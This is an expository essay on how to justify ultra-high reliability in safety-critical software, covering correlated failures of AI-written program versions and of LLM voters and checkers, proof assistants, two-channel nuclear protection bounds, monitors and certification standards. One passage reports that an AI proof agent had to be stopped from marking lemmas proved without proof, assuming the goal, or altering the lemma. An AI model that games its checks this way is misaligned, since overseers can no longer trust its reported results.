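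This is a good record, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to diversity, because there is no similar fleet without diverse software to compare it with. The record is also far too short to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 2008 upset illustrates a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail for the same reason. Every program that correctly followed the designers' faulty rule for false sensor readings would have made the same mistake.

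### Versions written by AI

Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, but AI can now write many versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code. They used the original specification with 69 combinations of agent, underlying model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

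| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three voted versions | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but voting reduced their failure rate only threefold, and their voted triples failed more often than the students' triples. If the agents' programs had failed independently, their triples would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million.

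Ron and colleagues stress that 68% of possible triples had no failures, and conclude that the approach is useful. However, nearly all the other triples failed on about 419 inputs each, roughly as often as one typical faulty version. The main cause was a geometry mistake shared by programs from different agents and in different languages. To decide whether three points fit inside a given circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Someone who picks three versions at random therefore gets either excellent protection or almost none, and a fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 tests.

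Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming-contest problems and 12 language models (AI models that generate text and code). Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made little difference.

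Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. This is discouraging for ultra-high reliability because the failures left after long testing probably involve unusual inputs. No combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone. The 12 models did not include the largest available, and the stronger models among them had more distinctive failures, so better models might gain more from voting.

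### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

In question-answering, however, evidence suggests that stronger models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

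Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong tended to agree with one another and outvote those that were right.

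Adding more models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where zero means no relationship and one means that the judges always err together. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that such a panel is worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, and independence predicts fewer than one.

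A low correlation between pairs doesn't rule out a failure of the whole group. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. Each pair looks independent, yet all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails at once. The rate of these joint failures limits the accuracy of any system that selects one of the models' answers, because when every model is wrong, there is no correct answer to select.

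Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Some of these shared failures may come from the test oracle rather than the models, because an error in the answer key or the grading program would make every model appear wrong. Chen had already regraded all the answers once, after finding that an earlier program misread the replies of wordy models.

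### Using one model to back up another

Companies often have one AI model check another's work, in the hope that the second will catch what the first gets wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple version of this, in which two models judge whether the same statements are true. If the models wrongly accept false statements with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both accept a false statement with probability

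p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

This is the covariance formula written in terms of the correlation. If both models have the same small error rate p, the first term is negligible and the result is about ρp. Adding a second model then multiplies the error rate by about ρ, however good the two models are.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models. In one of their analyses, pairing models from different families, such as those of different developers, lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. With a correlation of 0.26, the formula gives:

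| Error rate of each model | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, if correlation is 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the last row, assuming independence underestimates the probability of a joint failure by a factor of 260,000. The correlation of 0.26 comes from models that made frequent errors, and nobody has measured it for errors as rare as one in a million. It could be lower for such rare errors, though the results on edge cases suggest it could be higher.

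Choosing a model from another family also helped less than expected from the lower correlation. Both models accepted 8.9% of false statements when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. In a second analysis, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family. A checker from another family may have less in common with the first model but make more mistakes of its own.

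A second model that removes three-quarters of the remaining errors is still useful, especially if it is cheap, but that doesn't justify multiplying the two models' error rates. A very different backup, such as a simple program that engineers can prove correct, needs a separate argument.

Developers who want to claim more for an AI checker would have to measure how often it misses the first model's actual failures. Suppose the first model causes a serious failure on one task in a million, and the two together must fail on no more than one in a billion. The checker may then miss at most one failure in a thousand. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence, it would have to catch about 3,000 real failures without missing any, and the first model would need about three billion tasks to produce that many. Testers could write artificial failures instead, but a checker that catches all of those may still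 miss real ones, which tend to occur on inputs that are hard for both models.

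## Can proof supply the confidence that testing cannot?

A second program written to back up the first tends to fail on the same difficult inputs. A backup simple enough to prove correct might never fail. Tests can't show that it never will, because they cover only the inputs somebody ran, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. But a proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a description of the system, not to the machine in the aircraft or power station.

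### Every input at once

Suppose the elevator program reads three sensors and uses the middle value to guard against one broken sensor. If each reading has 16 bits, there are 2⁴⁸ combinations of readings, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Testing them all at ten a second would take about 890,000 years, but a few lines are enough to prove that, with one sensor broken, the middle value still lies within the range of the correct readings. If the broken sensor gives the highest or lowest value, the middle value comes from a working sensor. If the broken sensor gives the middle value, that value lies between two correct readings.

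The proof doesn't depend on how often any combination occurs, so nobody needs to know the operational profile. It covers a combination that arises once in a billion hours as firmly as one that arises every second. But it assumes that at most one sensor is broken. If ice blocked two sensors, the program could produce a wrong result even though the proof is valid.

In formal verification, engineers write the required behaviour as a mathematical statement, called a specification, and prove that the program satisfies it. They can also prove a single property of a design, for example that two parts of a system never get stuck waiting for each other.

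### Two reservations

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had two reservations about relying on proof, one of which was that people and their software tools make mistakes in proofs. An assessor could in principle give each proof a probability of being wrong, but would struggle to choose the number. An assessor who learned that a proof was wrong still couldn't infer the program's failure rate, which might be very high or very low. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem.

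They considered it a more fundamental problem that a proof is about a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match reality. Bridge builders face the same gap and allow for it with a safety margin, for example by designing for twice the expected load. Software has no comparable measure of stress, so nobody can make a program twice as strong as it needs to be. The gap is wider for neural networks, because their required behaviour is often hard to state precisely.

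Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems. In 1993 they knew of no such problems, and they couldn't foresee whether there would ever be many.

### Machine-checked proofs written by AI

Mistakes in proofs are now a much smaller concern, because engineers can write proofs in a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean. The assistant's core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed logical rules. Engineers have used these tools to verify CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system. The main obstacle has been labour, since an expert can spend hours or days on a single difficult lemma (an intermediate result).

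AI is removing that obstacle. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave the work to Claude Code, a general coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.7. The agent received the name of a lemma, read the relevant files and wrote a proof. If the kernel rejected the proof, the agent got the exact error and tried again, up to thirty times. The main test was Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules, as well as 217 about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. Earlier automated systems had proved 12% to 48% of the lemmas they attempted, mostly on easier material.

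The Iris lemmas already had published proofs, so the model may have seen some of them in training. But memory is unlikely to explain all of the agent's success, because it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet transferred from Coq to Lean. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent built for Rocq that proved over 90% of its targets in a project published after the underlying model's release.

These results suggest that the agent could save a large amount of expert work. At an average of one hour per lemma, the Iris core would take an expert more than two years of full-time work. The agent needed no expert help, and *RAIN* reports that its specialised agent costs significantly less than general coding agents.

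A kernel cannot, however, confirm that a statement is the one the engineers needed, only that it follows from its assumptions. Kan and colleagues had to stop the agent from marking lemmas as accepted without proof, adding an assumption that stated the goal, and dropping or changing the lemma it was supposed to prove.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) avoids writing a new specification by using an existing program as the reference. AI agents rewrite the program to run faster and prove that the new version still matches the original. This works well for optimisation, but the faster version keeps any mistake in the original's behaviour. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) argues that AI is removing the effort of writing specifications as well as proofs. Even if it does, somebody still has to judge whether a specification fits the world, and Littlewood and Strigini's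 more fundamental reservation was about that judgement.

### Why a proof doesn't give a failure rate

Suppose engineers prove that the elevator program meets its specification, and an assessor is 99.9% confident that the proof, the tools and the specification are all sound. The assessor then assigns the program a probability of perfection, q, of 0.999, where a perfect program is one that never fails critically. The remaining 0.001 is the probability that the program is imperfect, not its failure rate, because the proof gives no information about how often an imperfect program fails.

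Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) note in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* that 99% confidence in perfection gives the same assurance of failure-free operation as a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand over 100 demands, or about 10⁻⁶ per demand over 10,000.

Testing can then limit the harm if the proof turns out to be unsound. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor's average failure rate after T failure-free hours is at most about

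(1 − q) / (eT).

Raising q from 0.95 to 0.999 cuts the testing needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from about 2,200 years to 42 years. A thousand simulated copies could complete that in about two weeks, so a proof that justified 99.9% confidence would make it practical to test for the aviation target.

That conclusion fails if the same misunderstanding shaped both the specification and the test oracle.

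### A complex channel and a simple one

A probability of perfection is also useful when one channel backs up another. Littlewood and Rushby made this argument in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). It grew out of the difficulties of assessing Sizewell B, which one of them had worked on in the early 1990s.

The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and does many things, including testing its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system's required probability of failure on demand was 10⁻³. The secondary system does much less and doesn't depend on software. It is so simple that engineers might have been able to claim that it had no design faults.

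Each system also has four redundant channels, any two of which can trigger a shutdown (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). The redundancy helps if equipment breaks, while the difference between the two systems helps if a design is wrong. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, accepted a similar arrangement with a hardware-based secondary system for the UK HPR1000, a later reactor design.

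Littlewood and Rushby treat the whole primary system as channel A and the whole secondary system as channel B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The protection fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

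This step assumes the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The remaining step is

P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

Multiplying pA by pB is valid because B either contains a fault or it doesn't, and that doesn't change from one demand to the next. For given values of pA and pB, learning that B has a fault doesn't make A more likely to fail on the next demand.

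Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, picture the two events as draws from separate urns. The first urn contains all the demands the reactor might make, and the second contains all the programs developers might have written for channel B. Drawing a difficult demand from the first does not affect which program comes out of the second.

The assessor can't do this with two ordinary channels without also knowing the covariance between their difficulties. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by allowing for the strongest possible dependence whenever B is imperfect.

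If pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁷ per demand. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence by testing the whole system would take 30 million failure-free demands. Demonstrating pA for channel A takes only about 30,000, but someone must also justify 99.9% confidence that channel B is perfect.

The 10⁻⁷ figure is an average over possibilities. If 1,000 reactors each had a separately designed channel B, about one would have an imperfect B, and in the worst case its protection would fail on one demand in 10,000. The protection in the other 999 would never fail because of a design fault. If all 1,000 reactors shared one design for channel B, either all would be safe from such faults or all would be exposed.

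### Doubts about both channels

An assessor doesn't know pA and pB exactly, and the assessor's uncertainties about them may be correlated. If channel A fails a test because its developers misunderstood how the reactor behaves, the assessor should also worry about channel B.

Such doubts can make the calculated figure far too low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both teams worked from a bad requirement, in which case pA is 10⁻² and pB is 10⁻¹. Otherwise both are zero. On average, pA is then 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³, and multiplying these averages gives 10⁻⁷. But the average of the product is 0.01 × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times higher.

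Littlewood and Rushby argue that beliefs about the two channels should be linked only through causes common to both, such as a misunderstood requirement or shared equipment. They represent these with a single number, C, the assessor's probability that such a common fault exists. In the worst case, a common fault makes both channels fail on every demand. The chance of failure on a random demand is then at most

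C + (1 − C) × pA × pB,

which is slightly less than C + pA × pB. With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻⁴ and pB = 10⁻³, the result is 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. C accounts for 99% of it.

| C | pA | pB | Bound on failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first row is Littlewood and Rushby's own example, which they consider plausible and conservative for a well-designed system. The fourth row shows that the bound can't fall below C, even if channel B is certain to be perfect apart from common faults.

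### What a claim limit means

A claim limit is the lowest claimed failure probability a regulator will accept for a system, whatever the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly set it at around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and that guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. They interpret these limits as a judgement that assessors will always have some doubt about requirements and common causes. In their formula, a claim limit keeps C large enough to cover those doubts.

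This is why a claim limit can be reasonable even though the statistics of testing do not imply a fixed one. More tests of channel A or a better proof of channel B would not change C, because neither shows that engineers have understood the reactor correctly.

The figure of 10⁻⁵ is still a convention. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly put the chance of a genuine common-cause failure at 10⁻⁷ if the channels share almost nothing except the critical safety requirements. They suggest 10⁻⁵ because C also has to cover any other link between beliefs about the two channels. The assumption that a common fault defeats both channels on every demand is also very conservative. Such a fault would show up in the first test, unless the test oracle contained the same misunderstanding.

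Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether their result is a warning against extreme reliability claims or a sign that their method is too crude to assess them. The question matters for the proposed UK EPR, whose protection systems had a combined claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand. To support that claim with this formula, an assessor would have to set C below 10⁻⁹, at least ten thousand times lower than the recommended limit.

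Littlewood and Povyakalo developed an alternative that multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This holds however the two beliefs are related, so the method needs no separate C.

But the remaining 15% can matter more than the 10⁻⁸. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident in a limit of 10⁻⁵ for channel A and 95% confident in a limit of 10⁻² for channel B, where B counts as good enough if it fails on fewer than one demand in ten million. The assessor can be 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁷, yet the average failure probability could be as high as 0.05, because the doubts allow for a system that always fails. If the assessor can also rule out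 values above 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻¹ for B, that maximum falls to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still 26 times 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### When the argument is less reliable than its result

The same problem affects any calculation of a very small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and S means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

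P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has one chance in a thousand of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ to the risk, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. Calculating the one in a billion more precisely would make no practical difference.

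One chance in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The true error rate in these papers is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Safety arguments go through different checks, however, so retractions are an imperfect guide to how often they are wrong.

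An argument can go wrong in its theory, in its model of the particular case or in its calculations. Ord and colleagues write the probability that all three are adequate as

P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations).

A proof assistant brings the last factor close to one for a verified program, but it doesn't change the other two. If there is a 1% chance that the specification describes the aircraft wrongly, the argument has at least a 1% chance of being unsound, however carefully the kernel checks the proof.

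Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. They also reject the idea that the situation is hopeless because every argument might be flawed. A second, independent argument helps, because both are less likely to be wrong than one alone. Testing also helps, by providing an upper bound on how often the system could fail if the proof is unsound.

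Their test case was the risk that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts that must weigh such estimates, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far greater than that, so the number gives a court very little guidance.

### Monitors that act at the wrong time

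Unlike a reactor, which can usually shut down safely, an aircraft has to keep flying. Its designers can use a simple monitor that watches a complex program and raises an alarm if the program breaks a safety rule, so that another system takes over. Littlewood and Rushby show that the rate of undetected failures is at most the program's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from shared causes such as a common sensor. If the program fails once in a million hours and the probability that the monitor is imperfect is 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

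The monitor adds a new danger, because it may raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. A more reliable main program does not prevent this. Apart from shared causes, the rate of false alarms is at most the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, multiplied by the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise them. If an imperfect monitor would raise one false alarm every thousand hours, and a false alarm could cause a crash, the probability of imperfection would have to be about 10⁻⁶ to meet the aviation target. If a false alarm only makes the pilots check their fuel, that probability can be much higher.

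Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident that shows how hard it is to choose what a monitor should watch for. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor reset the equipment that carried the data, and the cockpit displays went blank for a while during the recovery. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof of its correctness would not have helped.

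In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers between tanks was giving correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system was designed to ignore its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that designers added this condition to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed between tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

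Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about monitors than about pairs of reactor channels. They think a monitor can be so different from the main program that an assessor needs only a small allowance for shared equipment, rather than a general one like C. That seems too optimistic when the two share sensors. The A330's computers mishandled false readings in 2008, and a monitor that relied on the same processed readings could have been misled too. A monitored property may also match the real danger in some situations but not others, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

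### Is pB only an opinion?

Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience of assessing probabilities such as pB = 10⁻³, and a sceptic might call the figure just an opinion expressed as a number. They still consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a highly assured channel. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter for engineers, lists the possible problems an assessor would have to consider: unsound proof tools and a specification that is inconsistent, wrong in places or incomplete.

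pB has a meaning beyond one person's opinion. If many similar teams used the same process to write a program for the same task, pB would be the share of programs that contained a critical fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use this interpretation in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018) to learn about pB from a developer's earlier products.

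Gathering enough evidence of perfection is difficult. If a process has produced n perfect programs in n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no other information gives the next one a probability of perfection of (n + 1)/(n + 2). This probability reaches 0.999 after 998 perfect programs. Demonstrating a probability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 perfect programs, with no failures.

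In the 2018 study, the number of earlier products matters more than how long each has run. In a simplified example, an assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time. Ten similar products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduce the doubt to 2.1%. A million demands each would make almost no further difference, but fifty products with 10,000 demands each reduce the doubt to 0.05%. In a more realistic model, a good record can raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7% if the assessor states too few beliefs, because the record might come from a process that makes very reliable programs but fewer perfect ones.

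Tests of channel B are also weak evidence of perfection. Zhao and colleagues (2015) consider an assessor who is 90% confident that a program is perfect and sees a 5% chance that its failure probability is above 10⁻³. In the worst case, 1,000 failure-free demands raise the confidence to 92.9%, and no number of demands can raise it above 94.7%, because the program might have a fault too rare for any test to trigger. If the assessor instead assumes that the possible failure probabilities follow a particular type of smooth curve, 10,000 demands raise the confidence to 99.3%, but much of that gain comes from the assumption.

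The 2017 study counts a program as "quasi-perfect" if its failure probability is below a chosen threshold, since such a rare fault would hardly matter in practice. In one example, the threshold is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor is 95% confident that at least 22% of programs from the process are perfect. That percentage comes from Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which six of the 27 versions never failed. After 100,000 failure-free demands, the upper limit on the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect is still 74%. After ten million, the limit drops to 0.014%, but by then the tests would support a failure probability of at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence without any argument about perfection.

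Zhao and colleagues also see a use for their 2018 method in regulation. A nuclear operator would have to give the regulator the seven numbers behind its confidence in perfection, and the two could negotiate over each one. The regulator could then see which opinion the conclusion depends on, though the numbers would still be opinions rather than measurements.

For modest claims, pB often doesn't need to be accurate. With C = 10⁻⁵ and pA = 10⁻⁴, raising pB from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ only doubles the bound, from about 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The objection is much more serious for a claim of 10⁻⁹ per demand. With the same channel A, pB would have to be 10⁻⁵ or lower even if C were zero. Demonstrating that from past products would take about 300,000 programs, all of them perfect.

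## How are aircraft and nuclear systems certified, and what does their record show?

Because no regulator can ask a manufacturer for 342,000 years of testing or 300,000 perfect programs, aviation authorities check how developers wrote and verified the software. They don't assign it a failure rate. British nuclear regulators accept numerical reliability claims but limit how strong they can be. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, links recommended practices to numerical reliability bands but doesn't require developers to show that the practices achieve those numbers. Airliners have an excellent record on coding mistakes. In the best-known accidents that involved software, the code followed its specification, but the specification was unsafe.

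### Objectives instead of a failure rate

Since 1992, developers of airliner software have followed DO-178B and then DO-178C, a light revision published in 2011. The aircraft's safety assessment assigns each program a level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. Higher levels have more objectives, up to 71 for level A, and someone other than the developer must do more of the checking.

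Level A software also has to meet a demanding standard of test coverage, which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft's weight is compressing both the left and the right landing gear. The tester needs three tests: both gears compressed, only the left, and only the right. These tests would catch the error if a programmer forgot one of the conditions, but they can't reveal that the rule itself is dangerous.

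DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability, citing a lack of confidence in the available methods. Littlewood and Strigini quoted a similar passage from earlier versions in 1993. They took it to mean that a very low failure probability is required but that, because nobody can prove it, an insufficient method will be accepted instead. Some readers called this interpretation a caricature.

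EASA, the European regulator, has been reluctant to rely on these objectives alone for flight controls. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA said at a meeting that it would not accept development assurance and quality assurance as the only protection against a common error that disables all the flight controls. EASA put this position in a 2014 draft that it never formally issued. In 2022, EASA and the FAA still disagreed about the value of separately written software.

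### A number with a floor under it

A 1991 draft guide for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, set 10⁻⁴ as the lowest probability of failure on demand that anyone could assume for safety-critical software. The limit allows for doubts that no test can remove about requirements and common-cause failures. Under this limit, a plant that needs stronger protection must have a second, different system, as Sizewell B does.

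The cap keeps claims about software within the range that testing can support. ONR, the British regulator, looks for two separate bodies of evidence, one about how well the system was developed and one from independent checks on the finished system, which can include statistical testing.

### Bands of reliability in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each has a band of permitted failure probabilities, and Annex D in Part 7 of the standard states how much failure-free operation would justify each level. The hours depend on which end of the band the developer has to reach:

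| Level | Failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours to show the top of the hourly band (95% confidence) | Hours to show the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |

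Annex D, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, gives larger figures for the required failure-free hours than Ladkin and Littlewood do. The choice of figures can decide a case, since a company with 10⁸ failure-free hours has more than three times what SIL 3 needs by the smaller figures but only a third by the larger ones.

Annex D is advisory and covers only existing software. For new software, the standard recommends development methods that become more demanding with each level. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, because a safety function's level comes with a reliability requirement, yet nobody has to show that the software meets its share of that requirement. They think this should be routine but know of very few cases where it has been done adequately. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still had not agreed on what following the practices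 for a level implies about the reliability of the resulting software.

### Should anyone put a number on design faults?

Many engineers think that asking for a numerical reliability figure does harm. Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners they respect who consider such figures infeasible for design faults, a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. These critics want better practices than the existing standards provide, but without numbers attached.

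Daniels and Tudor illustrate the danger with a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The zero-failure formula then gives at most a 0.2% chance of failure the next day, with 95% confidence, but the program is certain to fail that day. In another example, a program with a 16-bit counter works 65,535 times in a row and fails the next time.

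Both examples break the conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood set for using the formula. The first test never included the date that mattered, and in the second the outcome of each run depends on how many runs came before it. So the examples show misuse of the statistics rather than a flaw in them, but also how easily a competent tester could miss a broken condition. Daniels and Tudor accept that the method may suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs, but they agree with Littlewood and Strigini that it can't, in general, demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

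Littlewood and Strigini reject the argument, made by some people who cited their work, that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, DO-178B was right to certify software without a demonstration. A requirement that comes from an analysis of risk still applies when it is hard to check. Good practice may well make failures rarer, but there is little hard evidence of how much rarer. Littlewood and Strigini complain that even for formal methods, nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. This lack of evidence is also a problem for engineers who want better practices, because they need grounds for saying that those practices would lead to fewer accidents.

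Other specialists also doubt that following a development process shows a product to be dependable. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, writes that nobody has ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and the quality of the product. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but considers the link too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. It warns of a culture in which producers follow DO-178 and then claim the required dependability with no direct evidence about the product. It recommends that developers state their targets, choose their own methods and use evidence to argue that the product meets the targets.

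The lowest rates of delivered faults Ladkin knew of came from the British company Praxis, with 0.22 faults per thousand lines of code on one project and 0.04 on another. At the lower rate, a program of 100,000 lines, about the size of Sizewell B's primary protection software, would contain four faults. If faults are scattered at random, a program at that rate has to be shorter than about 1,300 lines to have a 95% chance of containing none. Critical faults would be rarer, because many faults could never cause a critical failure. Still, Ladkin says of claims of ultra-low failure rates, "Best simply to give them up", even when the software is developed with mathematical rigor.

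Safety engineers, however, still have to combine software with parts that do have failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, considers a system that fails if a component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. A common approach is to give the program an implausibly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the weak point. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, then the program and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ (assuming independence). This is ten times the probability that C fails, so improving C would hardly help.

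This is a good argument for Littlewood and Strigini's side. Refusing to estimate the software's reliability still leaves a made-up number in the calculation, which is what the critics fear. Ashmore doesn't expect every program to get an estimate, but many embedded programs are small enough for millions of tests, and an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would already improve decisions.

### How much the service record supports

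Daniels and Tudor think the situation is better than it looked in 1993, because there is now a long record. By 2022, after nearly 30 years of DO-178B and its successor, investigators had not blamed any hull loss in passenger service on software developed under these standards failing to implement its requirements.

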